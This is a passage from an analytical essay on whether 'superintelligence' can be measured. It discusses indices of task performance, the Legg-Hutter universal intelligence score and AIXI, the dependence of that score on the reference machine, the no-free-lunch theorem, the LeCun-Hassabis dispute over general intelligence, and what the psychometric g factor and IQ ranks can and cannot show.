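This is a version of an old problem about voting, with tasks in place of voters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, except in the simplest cases, no procedure for combining rankings can meet all four of these modest conditions: it handles any set of rankings, it ranks one option above another whenever every voter does, no single voter always decides the outcome, and the comparison of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

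The theorem assumes that we have only rankings to work with, so it does not show that overall intelligence is impossible. Scores can contain more information, but they may be hard to combine, since some tasks may have a ratio scale (seconds to find a proof) and others only an order (which of two poems is better). Hedden and Nebel discuss a later theorem, by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which seems to rule out any plausible way of combining scales of different types. They argue that it relies on too strict a view of measurement. If they are right, indices are possible, but there may be many acceptable ones, and anyone who proposes one has to defend it.

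An index of AI performance doesn't require intelligence to be a single trait. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose evaluating AI systems by how generally they perform across a range of tasks, without assuming a hidden trait behind the scores. They warn that a plain average changes arbitrarily with the choice of tasks, so they suggest arranging tasks by difficulty and looking at how success declines as the tasks get harder. But they tie difficulty to the resources a task takes, and those depend on who or what is solving it. For example, multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator.

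### Who is the best human?

The top row of the table combines scores from different people. A mathematician might have scored the 90 on task 1 and a diplomat the 80 on task 2, and there may be no living person who comes close to all four scores.

For dominance, it doesn't matter whether a machine is compared with each individual or with a composite of the best human scores. A machine that beats every individual at every task also beats the composite, and vice versa, because the composite's score on each task is the highest score of any real person.

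It makes a large difference for an index. Suppose each of the four record-holders scores 50 on the other three tasks and nobody else does better overall. Then the highest plain average of any living person is 60, held by the person who scores 90 on task 1, while the composite averages 75. A machine that scored 80, 70, 60 and 50 would average 65 and be smarter than any human on this index, although a different human specialist would beat it at each task.

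### What may "virtually all" leave out?

Hedges such as "virtually all" don't specify which tasks may be exceptions. If finding buried acorns counts as a task, people aren't better than squirrels at everything, but that exception doesn't matter because Bostrom's definition covers only domains "of interest". Other exceptions would matter more. A machine might beat everyone at 99 tasks out of 100 but be unable to keep to a plan for longer than a day, so it couldn't build a power station on its own.

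There is also no natural way to count tasks. Suppose a test has twenty categories and puts all work with people into one of them. A machine that is ahead in everything except work with people gets 19 out of 20, or 95 per cent. If the designers split that category into negotiating, teaching and managing, the same machine gets 19 out of 22, or 86 per cent. Counting tasks equally is therefore a way of weighting them, and it has some of the same problems as the index.

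In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tries to quantify both the margin and the coverage. His scale, modelled on the Kardashev ranking of civilisations by the energy they can extract, ranks AI systems from level 0 (fixed automation) to level 5 (superintelligence). He sorts tasks into families and compares the system's average score in each family with that of a group of human experts (or the best automated system) under the same conditions. The margin is the system's lead divided by the standard error of that lead. For superintelligence he suggests a margin of at least 2 in at least 95 per cent of families.

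Dividing by the standard error makes the margin a measure of how sure we can be that the lead is real, not of how big it is. Suppose the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100. In a family of five tasks, the smallest that Chojecki allows, the system needs a lead of about 9 points to pass. In a family of 400 tasks, it needs only one point. The threshold of 2 is a reasonable test of whether the machine is better than the experts, but not of whether it is far better, as Good's phrase "far surpass" requires.

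The result also depends heavily on how tasks are grouped into families. Chojecki counts the families equally and leaves the division to whoever designs the test, so the problem of splitting categories applies here too. He averages scores within each family, so high scores on some tasks can hide failures on others. His rule is also stricter than the 95 per cent suggests, because it requires a margin of 2 in *every* family. He acknowledges that this makes the coverage 100 per cent and says he keeps the lower figure as a reminder, but a later proof in the paper treats 95 per cent as sufficient. This leaves it unclear whether a superintelligence may be weak in some families.

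His definition has requirements that the standard ones lack, such as an index of ten abilities and a limit on how far self-improvement may slow down. A machine could beat every team of experts at everything and still not meet it because its self-improvement had slowed too much.

To penalise uneven profiles, the index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, this would give X 88.0, Y 75.7 and the humans 74.2 in the example above, so Y's very high scores on two tasks hardly help it. But a geometric mean depends on where zero is, and Chojecki suggests setting the zero at the performance of a good existing system. If we move the zero up by 25 points on every task, Y gets 38.4 and the humans get 48.7, which puts the humans ahead of Y.

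### Distances and ratios

Words like "far" and "much" in the definitions mean that a superintelligence must have a large lead as well as dominance. We can measure that lead without a single scale for all tasks, for example by games won out of a hundred in chess and by the hours it takes to find a proof in mathematics.

Statements about how far apart whole minds are do need a common scale. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow scenario in which computers gain two points a year on a scale of intelligence. They match the village idiot in 2050 and Einstein in 2120, and by 2190 they have an IQ of 340, "as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot". The dates imply scores of 60, 200 and 340, so both gaps are 140 points. Squaring the scores gives 3,600, 40,000 and 115,600, which keeps the order but makes the second gap about twice the first. The quoted comparison is therefore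 true only if the points are equal steps all the way up. IQ points may not be, because they are based on a person's rank among other people, and nobody has an IQ of 340.

"As far above us as we are above mice" can also loosely mean that the machine would do things we could neither understand nor prevent. This claim doesn't require intelligence to be a single scale, but it does require evidence about what the machine could do, which the comparison with mice doesn't provide.

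"A thousand times smarter" is harder to defend, because it needs a true zero of intelligence. Kelly himself writes about physicists "1,000 times smarter than they are now" to argue that they would learn nothing new without a particle collider, but his argument works just as well with "much" in place of the number. Ratios of speed, such as DeepMind's factor of ten, are meaningful because time has a true zero. The Legg–Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence, gives every possible agent a number, but that alone doesn't make ratios between scores meaningful.

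Forecasts of explosive growth often depend on such a number. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from 2018, finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's 2014 book: the ability to do most of what human minds do, a quantity on a single dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. The essay argues that Bostrom needs the single quantity when he writes an equation for how quickly intelligence grows, but needs the broad range of abilities when he says the machine could hack, persuade and do research. A commenter replied that the single quantity is a distraction, since an AI could improve on several variables at once. The commenter is right that rapid improvement could happen this way, but anyone who forecasts that intelligence will double every six months still has to specify which quantity will double.

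| Statement | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "Better than every human at every task" | An order on each task |
| "Far better than every human at virtually every task" | A way to recognise a big lead on each task, and an agreed list of tasks |
| "Smarter than any human overall" | An index, or agreement among all reasonable weightings |
| "As far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot" | One interval scale for all minds |
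| "A thousand times smarter", "intelligence doubles every six months" | One ratio scale for all minds |
| "A thousand times faster" | A clock, and tasks that both can do |

The definitions by Good, Bostrom, the Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Genewein and colleagues all belong in the second row. Kelly's objection doesn't refute them, but it does count against charts that put mice, people and machines on one line to show how far apart they are.

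## Can one number measure the intelligence of any possible mind?

A chart that puts mice, people and machines on one line needs a rule for giving each a number. The most developed rule comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who now works there. It gives a number to anything that can act and receive information. But the number depends on the computer used to define it, and with some choices of computer, an agent that does nothing can score near the top.

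### The Legg–Hutter score

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. An *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with. In each round the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The rewards define the goal, so an environment for chess would reward the agent for winning.

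Their example is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if they guess correctly. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

The score adds up an agent's results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in E

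- π is the agent, or more exactly its complete rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could generate, including random behaviour. Legg and Hutter require that the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
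- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit environment 1/1,024.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity.

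The weights lead to some surprising rankings. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complicated environment. A crude program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment. If the shortest program for chess takes 1,000 bits, the difference between hopeless and perfect play changes an agent's score by less than 10^−301.

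Legg and Hutter are happy with this because they want to measure breadth. But it is awkward for anyone who wants to use the score to define superintelligence, because the tasks people care about most, such as curing a disease, take many bits to describe and so count for little towards it. Legg and Hutter also don't know how well people would score. They point out that much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information, and they wonder whether people might score no higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Until we know where people fall on the scale, we can't use it to define what counts as far above human intelligence.

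The score also treats failing to pursue the reward as a lack of intelligence, so a brilliant machine with goals of its own could score badly. An agent that understood every environment perfectly but tried to minimize its reward would get the lowest score of all, although Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that scoring that low is exactly as hard as scoring very high.

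### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

An agent's Legg–Hutter score equals its expected reward from a lottery that puts it into a random environment without revealing which one. Each environment's chance of being drawn equals its weight. If the weights add up to less than 1, there is a chance that no environment is drawn, in which case the agent gets no reward.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the optimal agent for this lottery. It starts with the weights as its probabilities for the different environments. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of environments that predicted the observation well and lower the others. It then considers every way the future could go and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can beat it on average, because the score is the expected reward that AIXI maximises. The two match because Legg and Hutter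 derived the score from earlier work on AIXI.

AIXI can still lose in a particular environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn, asks "Yes or No?" each time, and hands over the note when the player says "Yes". Any sensible player has learned the pattern by the thirteenth note and says "Yes" again, but this time the questioner shoots them. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if that choice sometimes fails.

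No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require checking what every shorter program does. Some programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. Even if K were known, planning over every possible future would take an impossible amount of computation.

To approximate the score, Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents in a large random sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. The C-Test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, uses such a measure to grade letter puzzles. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and harder puzzles have higher values. People have taken the test with plausible results, but it only requires them to spot patterns, never to act. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted something broader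 in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where they describe the full score as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the right answer without ever showing how close it is.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The definition of K must therefore specify a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program and whose language is used to measure length. Many such machines exist, and switching between them can reverse the ranking of two agents.

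Suppose there are three environments, A, B and C. Agent P earns a reward of 1 in A and nothing in the others, while agent Q earns 1 in B, 1 in C and nothing in A.

| | Length of A | Length of B | Length of C | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Second machine | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0.0625 | 0.375 |

P scores higher than Q with the first machine, but Q scores six times as high as P with the second, even though neither agent has changed. The ratio of their scores therefore doesn't measure how many times smarter one is than the other.

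A theorem limits how much program lengths can differ between reference machines. Any reference machine can run another's programs if it is first given a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter for a very long program, but the Legg–Hutter score depends most on the shortest programs, where each bit of difference halves or doubles a weight. In the table, no length changes by more than two bits.

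Legg and Hutter saw this problem in 2007 and expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided that the reference machine was simple. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that it could be severe. For any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, they describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, the agent never receives any reward again, which they call "hell". They then construct a reference machine that gives this environment about half of the total weight.

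An AIXI built on that machine follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It never discovers that the threat is empty, because an agent that obeys sees the same things whether or not there is a hell. If the policy is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while someone guessing by coin toss would get about half.

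Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI with a badly chosen machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses an ordinary one. If the measure uses a bad machine instead, an ordinary AIXI can score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. They also conclude that for any policy a program can carry out, some choice of machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They call Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective", whereas the 2007 paper had listed objectivity among the measure's advantages.

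They also prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for every agent there is an environment that rewards its choices and punishes different ones. So a claim that a machine is better than people at everything has to refer to a limited list of tasks, such as the "domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a machine that stops a time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

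The usual defence is that these machines are contrived and that a natural choice would limit the damage. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines by how easily they can imitate one another, and proved that his method has no solution. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen, and may not exclude the contrived machines. If AIXI is to obey whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, the contrived machine can run any ordinary program using only about ten extra bits.

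Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, favouring the more likely ones, and acts for a time as if it were true. Such an agent will eventually test the threat of hell. This improves the agent, but the score still depends just as much on the reference machine.

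The defence probably works for large differences. It is hard to imagine a sensible reference machine on which a program that always presses the same button scores higher than a human being. For close comparisons, choosing a machine is much like choosing weights for an ordinary index, and the choice still needs to be justified.

Even a perfect definition of "natural" would not explain why simplicity should count so much. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simplicity may help us judge which explanation is true, but that doesn't make it a good guide to which tasks matter.

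### No free lunch

Some critics say that no mind can be good at everything, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem concerns algorithms that look for the best of a finite number of options by trying them one at a time. It shows that all such algorithms that never try the same option twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options, with equal weight for each.

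A simpler case shows why. Suppose a coin has come up heads twice, you must guess the next two results, and all four possible continuations are equally likely. Guessing heads both times gets one right on average. So does guessing tails both times or using any cleverer rule, because for every continuation on which a rule does well, there is another on which it does equally badly.

The result depends on the equal weights, which amount to assuming a world without patterns, where past experience doesn't help predict the future. Our world has patterns. Unsupported objects keep falling, and yesterday's bread recipe still works, so an agent that learns from experience can do better than others across a huge range of real tasks. Legg and Hutter answer the objection the same way, noting that their weights are not equal. Accepting equal weights would also mean accepting that a scientist is no better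 than a mouse or a random guesser.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem against definitions of AGI that claim true generality. They also argue that an agent with finite energy and infinitely many tasks can devote almost no energy to each. This argument isn't decisive, because not every task has to be learned separately. Someone who learns algebra gets better at physics, accounting and engineering at once, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they share a structure.

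They also call the Legg–Hutter definition infeasible because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments. That is a fair criticism of it as an engineering goal, but it can still work as a measure, since it can score agents that are strong in only some environments.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, co-wrote that paper. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His main example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because we can't remember and search enough possible moves.

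Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system can, in principle, learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models approximate such systems. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

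Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two terms, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could compute anything with unlimited resources, a real one has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and planning, and that we don't notice what we can't do. Bats and other animals, for example, find their way by echolocation, which people can't do well. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards.

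Hassabis's appeal to unlimited resources sets the standard for general intelligence too low. A home computer from 1985 could also run any program with unlimited time and memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. The standard should be how much a system can learn with the resources it has.

Counting the share of all possible problems that people can solve sets the standard too high. The number of possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer to each string of twenty bits is 315,653 digits long. Nearly all of these rules are random lists of about a million answers, with no pattern to learn. Any mind could at best memorise such a list, so failing to master them is not evidence that human intelligence is specialised. The share of problems with some pattern that people can learn to solve would be more informative, but neither side has an estimate of it.

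The dispute has little bearing on superintelligence. According to a forum discussion, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun accepts that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", so his complaint seems to be at least partly about terminology. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and proposed "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead. A machine that greatly surpassed people in all those domains would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, whether or not human intelligence counts as general. If people are as bad at chess as LeCun says, they may also be bad at other things, and so easier to surpass.

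Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement that is itself very ambitious. "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" would be able to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't. The main difference from the usual definitions of superintelligence is that the machine must be able to learn each task, but need not already be good at it. They expect to achieve this with specialised systems, or combinations of them, and doubt that one AI will ever be best at both protein folding and laundry folding. They want to measure progress by how fast a system learns. But a system may learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly, so someone would still have to choose and weight the tasks to calculate an overall speed, and they leave open which tasks count as useful.

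### Measuring how efficiently a mind learns

Their idea resembles one that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from what it had already met. If two players with similar starting knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten matches and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent on this measure.

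The Legg–Hutter score partly reflects how quickly an agent learns, because a slow learner collects less reward while learning. But it doesn't depend on how the agent got its abilities. A gigantic table of answers prepared in advance would score as highly as an agent that worked them all out, and Legg and Hutter say they don't care which it is as long as it performs well. They also exclude computing resources from the definition, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

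The two measures can disagree about the same machine. Suppose a program needed a thousand lifetimes of reading to become a better lawyer than anyone alive. Chollet's measure would give it a lower score for needing so much reading, whereas its clients and opponents would care only about how well it argued. The usual definitions of superintelligence are also based on performance, not on how much reading it took. Learning efficiency becomes important when a machine faces something new to everyone, such as a new disease, because there is little to read about it.

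Chollet's claims are also narrower than Legg and Hutter's. He says human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense" and recommends people as the standard for measuring progress. Goldfeder and colleagues call limited generality a contradiction in terms and the human standard a distraction from building systems that surpass people.

### What DeepMind takes from the score

DeepMind's 2026 paper on superintelligence, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote with twelve others, uses the Legg–Hutter score as its theoretical background. In it, Genewein and colleagues describe a continuum from human-level AGI through ASI to AIXI at the top. They say this means they don't need exact thresholds, only a significant difference in score between AGI and ASI.

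They add that their use of the score "is not literal". For readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad, they suggest limiting it to tasks of "current and future human interest", although AIXI would lose many of its mathematical guarantees under a strict limit. They acknowledge that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. They also mention that AIXI is not computable, so an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside the set over which the score is defined. A recent extension of the theory is meant to address this.

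The caveat is necessary because their definition of ASI and the continuum measure different things. The definition requires a system to beat large groups of experts at virtually everything people do, but most of those tasks carry almost no weight in the Legg–Hutter score. A machine could therefore meet the definition and score only slightly above a person, or possibly below. The theory precisely defines the best possible agent for a given reference machine, but it doesn't establish where people stand relative to that agent, or whether the abilities a machine would need to surpass people tend to occur together.

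## Do people and animals have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistic called the *general factor*, or g, but they disagree about what causes it. Because g describes how people differ from one another, it gives little reason to expect the same pattern in a machine.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

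In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published tests of 123 people, most of them children at a village school in Berkshire or at an upper-class preparatory school. He ranked them by schoolwork or by how clever other people thought them, and also by how well they could tell apart two musical notes, weights or shades. Then he calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means that they match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

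These are his figures for 22 boys at the preparatory school, all of whom took music lessons:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | |
| Telling notes apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

All the correlations are positive. The correlation between a boy's ability to tell notes apart and his musical talent was only 0.40, lower than the correlation between that ability and his performance in Latin and Greek.

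Spearman's explanation was that every ability depends partly on a common "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and partly on something of its own. If so, the correlation between two tests is the product of their *loadings*, which are their correlations with the common factor. Tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 with one another. Researchers see only the correlations between tests, but they can calculate the loadings from them. Here 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 gives 0.64, the square of the first test's loading. This is also the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. With more than three tests, no loadings will fit exactly, so researchers use the ones that fit best.

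A single factor would also make the bottom two rows of the table proportional. Dividing the figures for pitch by those for musical talent gives 1.05, 1.14, 1.06 and 0.88, which is fairly close to constant for a sample of 22 boys.

But Spearman overestimated the factor. After correcting for errors of measurement, he attributed to it 99 per cent of the differences in Classics and 74 per cent of those in mathematics. The same kind of correction gave him impossible correlations of 1.01 and 1.04 elsewhere, which he averaged with lower estimates to get 1.

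Larger studies give lower figures. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, say that g accounts for around 40 per cent of the differences in scores, while *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives 40 to 60 per cent. The figures partly depend on the method. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used two methods on the same four tests, taken by about 27,000 people. The first principal component, a weighted total that captures as much as possible of *all* the differences in scores, accounted for 55 per cent. A general factor, which covers only what the tests have in common, accounted for 40 per cent. The 55 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the first principal component of even four unrelated tests would account for about 25 per cent.

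g may leave more than half of the differences unexplained, but it is a robust finding. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that if the same people take two different sets of varied tests, the two general factors agree closely, so a person's rank doesn't depend much on which tests they took. Burkart and colleagues add that g predicts school achievement, job performance and even health better than any specific ability does on its own.

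Individual test questions fit the pattern less well. *g versus c* describes an archive of hundreds of data sets in which low, zero and negative correlations between items are common, and suggests that test designers should remove the items responsible, the "rotten apples". Removing them gives a better measure of g, but the remaining items then correlate partly because the designers selected them that way.

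### Four explanations of g

The obvious explanation is that people differ in one underlying ability, such as reasoning power or mental speed, which every test requires, so anyone with more of it does better on all of them. People with higher g tend to have larger brains, which supports this explanation. So does the average correlation of 0.72 that Burkart and colleagues report between g and working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it.

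The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations don't require any such ability. Suppose a mind has 100 independent components, each better in some people than in others, and each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 components, half of what each uses, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. An analysis of the scores would therefore find a general factor that accounts for about half of the differences, even though people with one good component are no more likely to have another.

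On Thomson's account, the correlations would vanish if each test measured only one thing. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says this account would make them "essentially a measurement artifact", but adds that such pure tests seem impossible to make. Psychologists have largely ignored the theory, but it is hard to dismiss.

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed that abilities help one another to grow. A child who reads well gets more out of a mathematics lesson, for example, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In a simple version with two abilities, each might end up at its own natural limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other. A child whose limits are 10 and 10 reaches 14.3 in both. A child whose limits are 20 and 10 reaches 25.3 in the first and 17.6 in the second, so the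 second ability is higher than the other child's although its own limit is the same. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally among children, the adult abilities will still have a correlation of about 0.55.

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) revived Thomson's idea in a different form. It divides the components into specialised processes, such as those for words or shapes, and general ones, such as control of attention, which many kinds of test require. Someone who can't keep their attention on a hard question will get it wrong whether it is about words or shapes, and a large vocabulary won't make up for that. On this account, scores on very different tests rise and fall together because the tests depend on the same general processes. But control of attention is no more general intelligence than good eyesight is, even though poor eyesight would also lower a person's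 score on every written test.

All four explanations predict the correlations that Spearman found, so tests that people take on a single occasion can't show which is right. The evidence about brains doesn't settle it either, because if Thomson was right, someone with more good components will do better on most tests, and a larger brain may have more of them. Following the same children for several years is more promising. If abilities help one another, a child with an unusually large vocabulary should make faster progress in reasoning than other children who started with the same reasoning score. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* concludes that there is still "mystery" about the cause.

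### Why g doesn't extend to machines

Nobody can calculate g from one person's scores, because g summarises the differences between people. If everybody had the same abilities, there would be no g, but people could still reason as well as they do now. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* calls g "populational" for this reason and treats the generality of a single agent as needing its own measure.

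Researchers who see g as one underlying ability think it causes people's test scores. Kovacs and Conway (2019) think g is a consequence of the scores, and that IQ is an index of many specific abilities. A stock-market index is similarly a useful summary of share prices, but it doesn't cause them to rise. If Kovacs and Conway are right, an engineer could increase a machine's general intelligence only by improving particular abilities.

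The explanations also imply different things about whether a machine's abilities would improve together. If g is one ability and a machine relies on it too, improving it would improve everything the machine does. If g comes from shared components, improving one component would improve only the tasks that use it in that machine, and these may not be the tasks that share a component in the brain. If g comes from abilities helping one another to grow, the answer depends on whether learning one subject helps the machine learn the next.

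Human brains all have much the same design, so even strong evidence that g is a single ability in people wouldn't show that it is one in other kinds of mind. Similarly, tall people usually have both long arms and long legs, but this pattern need not hold for something with a different design. Researchers can look for a general factor in AI systems, but they need scores from AI systems to do it.

### Are the ablest people good at everything?

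Since the definitions of superintelligence refer to the *best* human minds, it matters whether abilities correlate as strongly in exceptional people as in everyone else. Spearman suggested in 1927 that they don't, and that g accounts for less of the variation in test scores among people of high ability.

Some large studies support him. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study in which researchers divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. The first principal component of seven other tests accounted for 43.6 per cent of the differences among the low scorers and 36.2 per cent among the high scorers. The figures were 52.9 and 46.2 per cent when they divided the children by spatial ability, and 46.2 and 40.9 per cent when they divided them by numerical ability.

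The overall evidence is weaker. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, a meta-analysis found the effect, but only slightly more than half of the studies in it directly confirmed Spearman's hypothesis, and the effect seems small. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) tested British twins at ages seven, nine and ten. The first component accounted for more of the variation in scores among the less able half every time, but the difference was mostly too small to rule out chance. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) used a simulation to show that the effect can also arise without any difference in how abilities are organised. Children who are ill or don't care about the test do badly on every part of it, so scores on the different parts correlate more strongly among low scorers.

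None of this tells us much about geniuses. Arden and Plomin's high-ability group was simply the better half of an ordinary sample.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, is more useful here. The study is following more than 5,000 talented people in five groups over a planned fifty years, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. It found four of the groups by giving seventh graders, aged about twelve or thirteen, the SAT, a university admissions exam meant for much older students. An ordinary school test would have been too easy to show differences among these children.

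*Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reviews what became of these children. Their overall ability predicted how much they achieved, and the balance between their mathematical and verbal scores predicted their field. Those who were relatively better at mathematics tended towards science and technology, and those relatively better with words tended towards the humanities.

Many children who are exceptional at either mathematical or verbal reasoning are not exceptional at both. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* describes a study by Benbow and Minor of 144 precocious thirteen-year-olds, of whom 106 qualified for their mathematical reasoning alone, 20 for their verbal reasoning alone and 18 for both. The children who qualified in mathematics alone did better on spatial and non-verbal tests, while those who qualified in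 verbal reasoning alone did better on tests of words and general knowledge. The proportions depend on how the researchers recruited the children, so they don't show how rare it is to be exceptional at both.

This is compatible with a strong general factor. Suppose that mathematical and verbal ability both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6. People who are as good at mathematics as the top one in about 30,000 will then, on average, be as good with words as the top one in 120. A university of 20,000 students would have at least 160 people with that level of verbal ability. Spearman found a clearer example at the preparatory school, where the best musician was "far from standing high intellectually".

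So no living person is likely to be the best at mathematics, persuasion and engineering at once. A machine that surpassed the best people in all three would have a combination of abilities that the general factor doesn't produce in people.

### IQ is a rank

An IQ score is a person's rank expressed as a number. Test designers give the test to a large sample of people, put the scores in order, and convert each position into a number so that the results form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of people gets 115, and someone who does better than 97.7 per cent gets 130, regardless of how much better they did. People who speculate about a machine with an IQ of 1,000 are therefore treating a rank as though it were a quantity like temperature.

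The top-ranked person among the world's roughly 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average on the bell curve, with an IQ of about 195. In practice no test could identify that person, because test designers typically compare scores with those of a few thousand people, far too few to distinguish a one-in-a-million score from a one-in-a-billion score.

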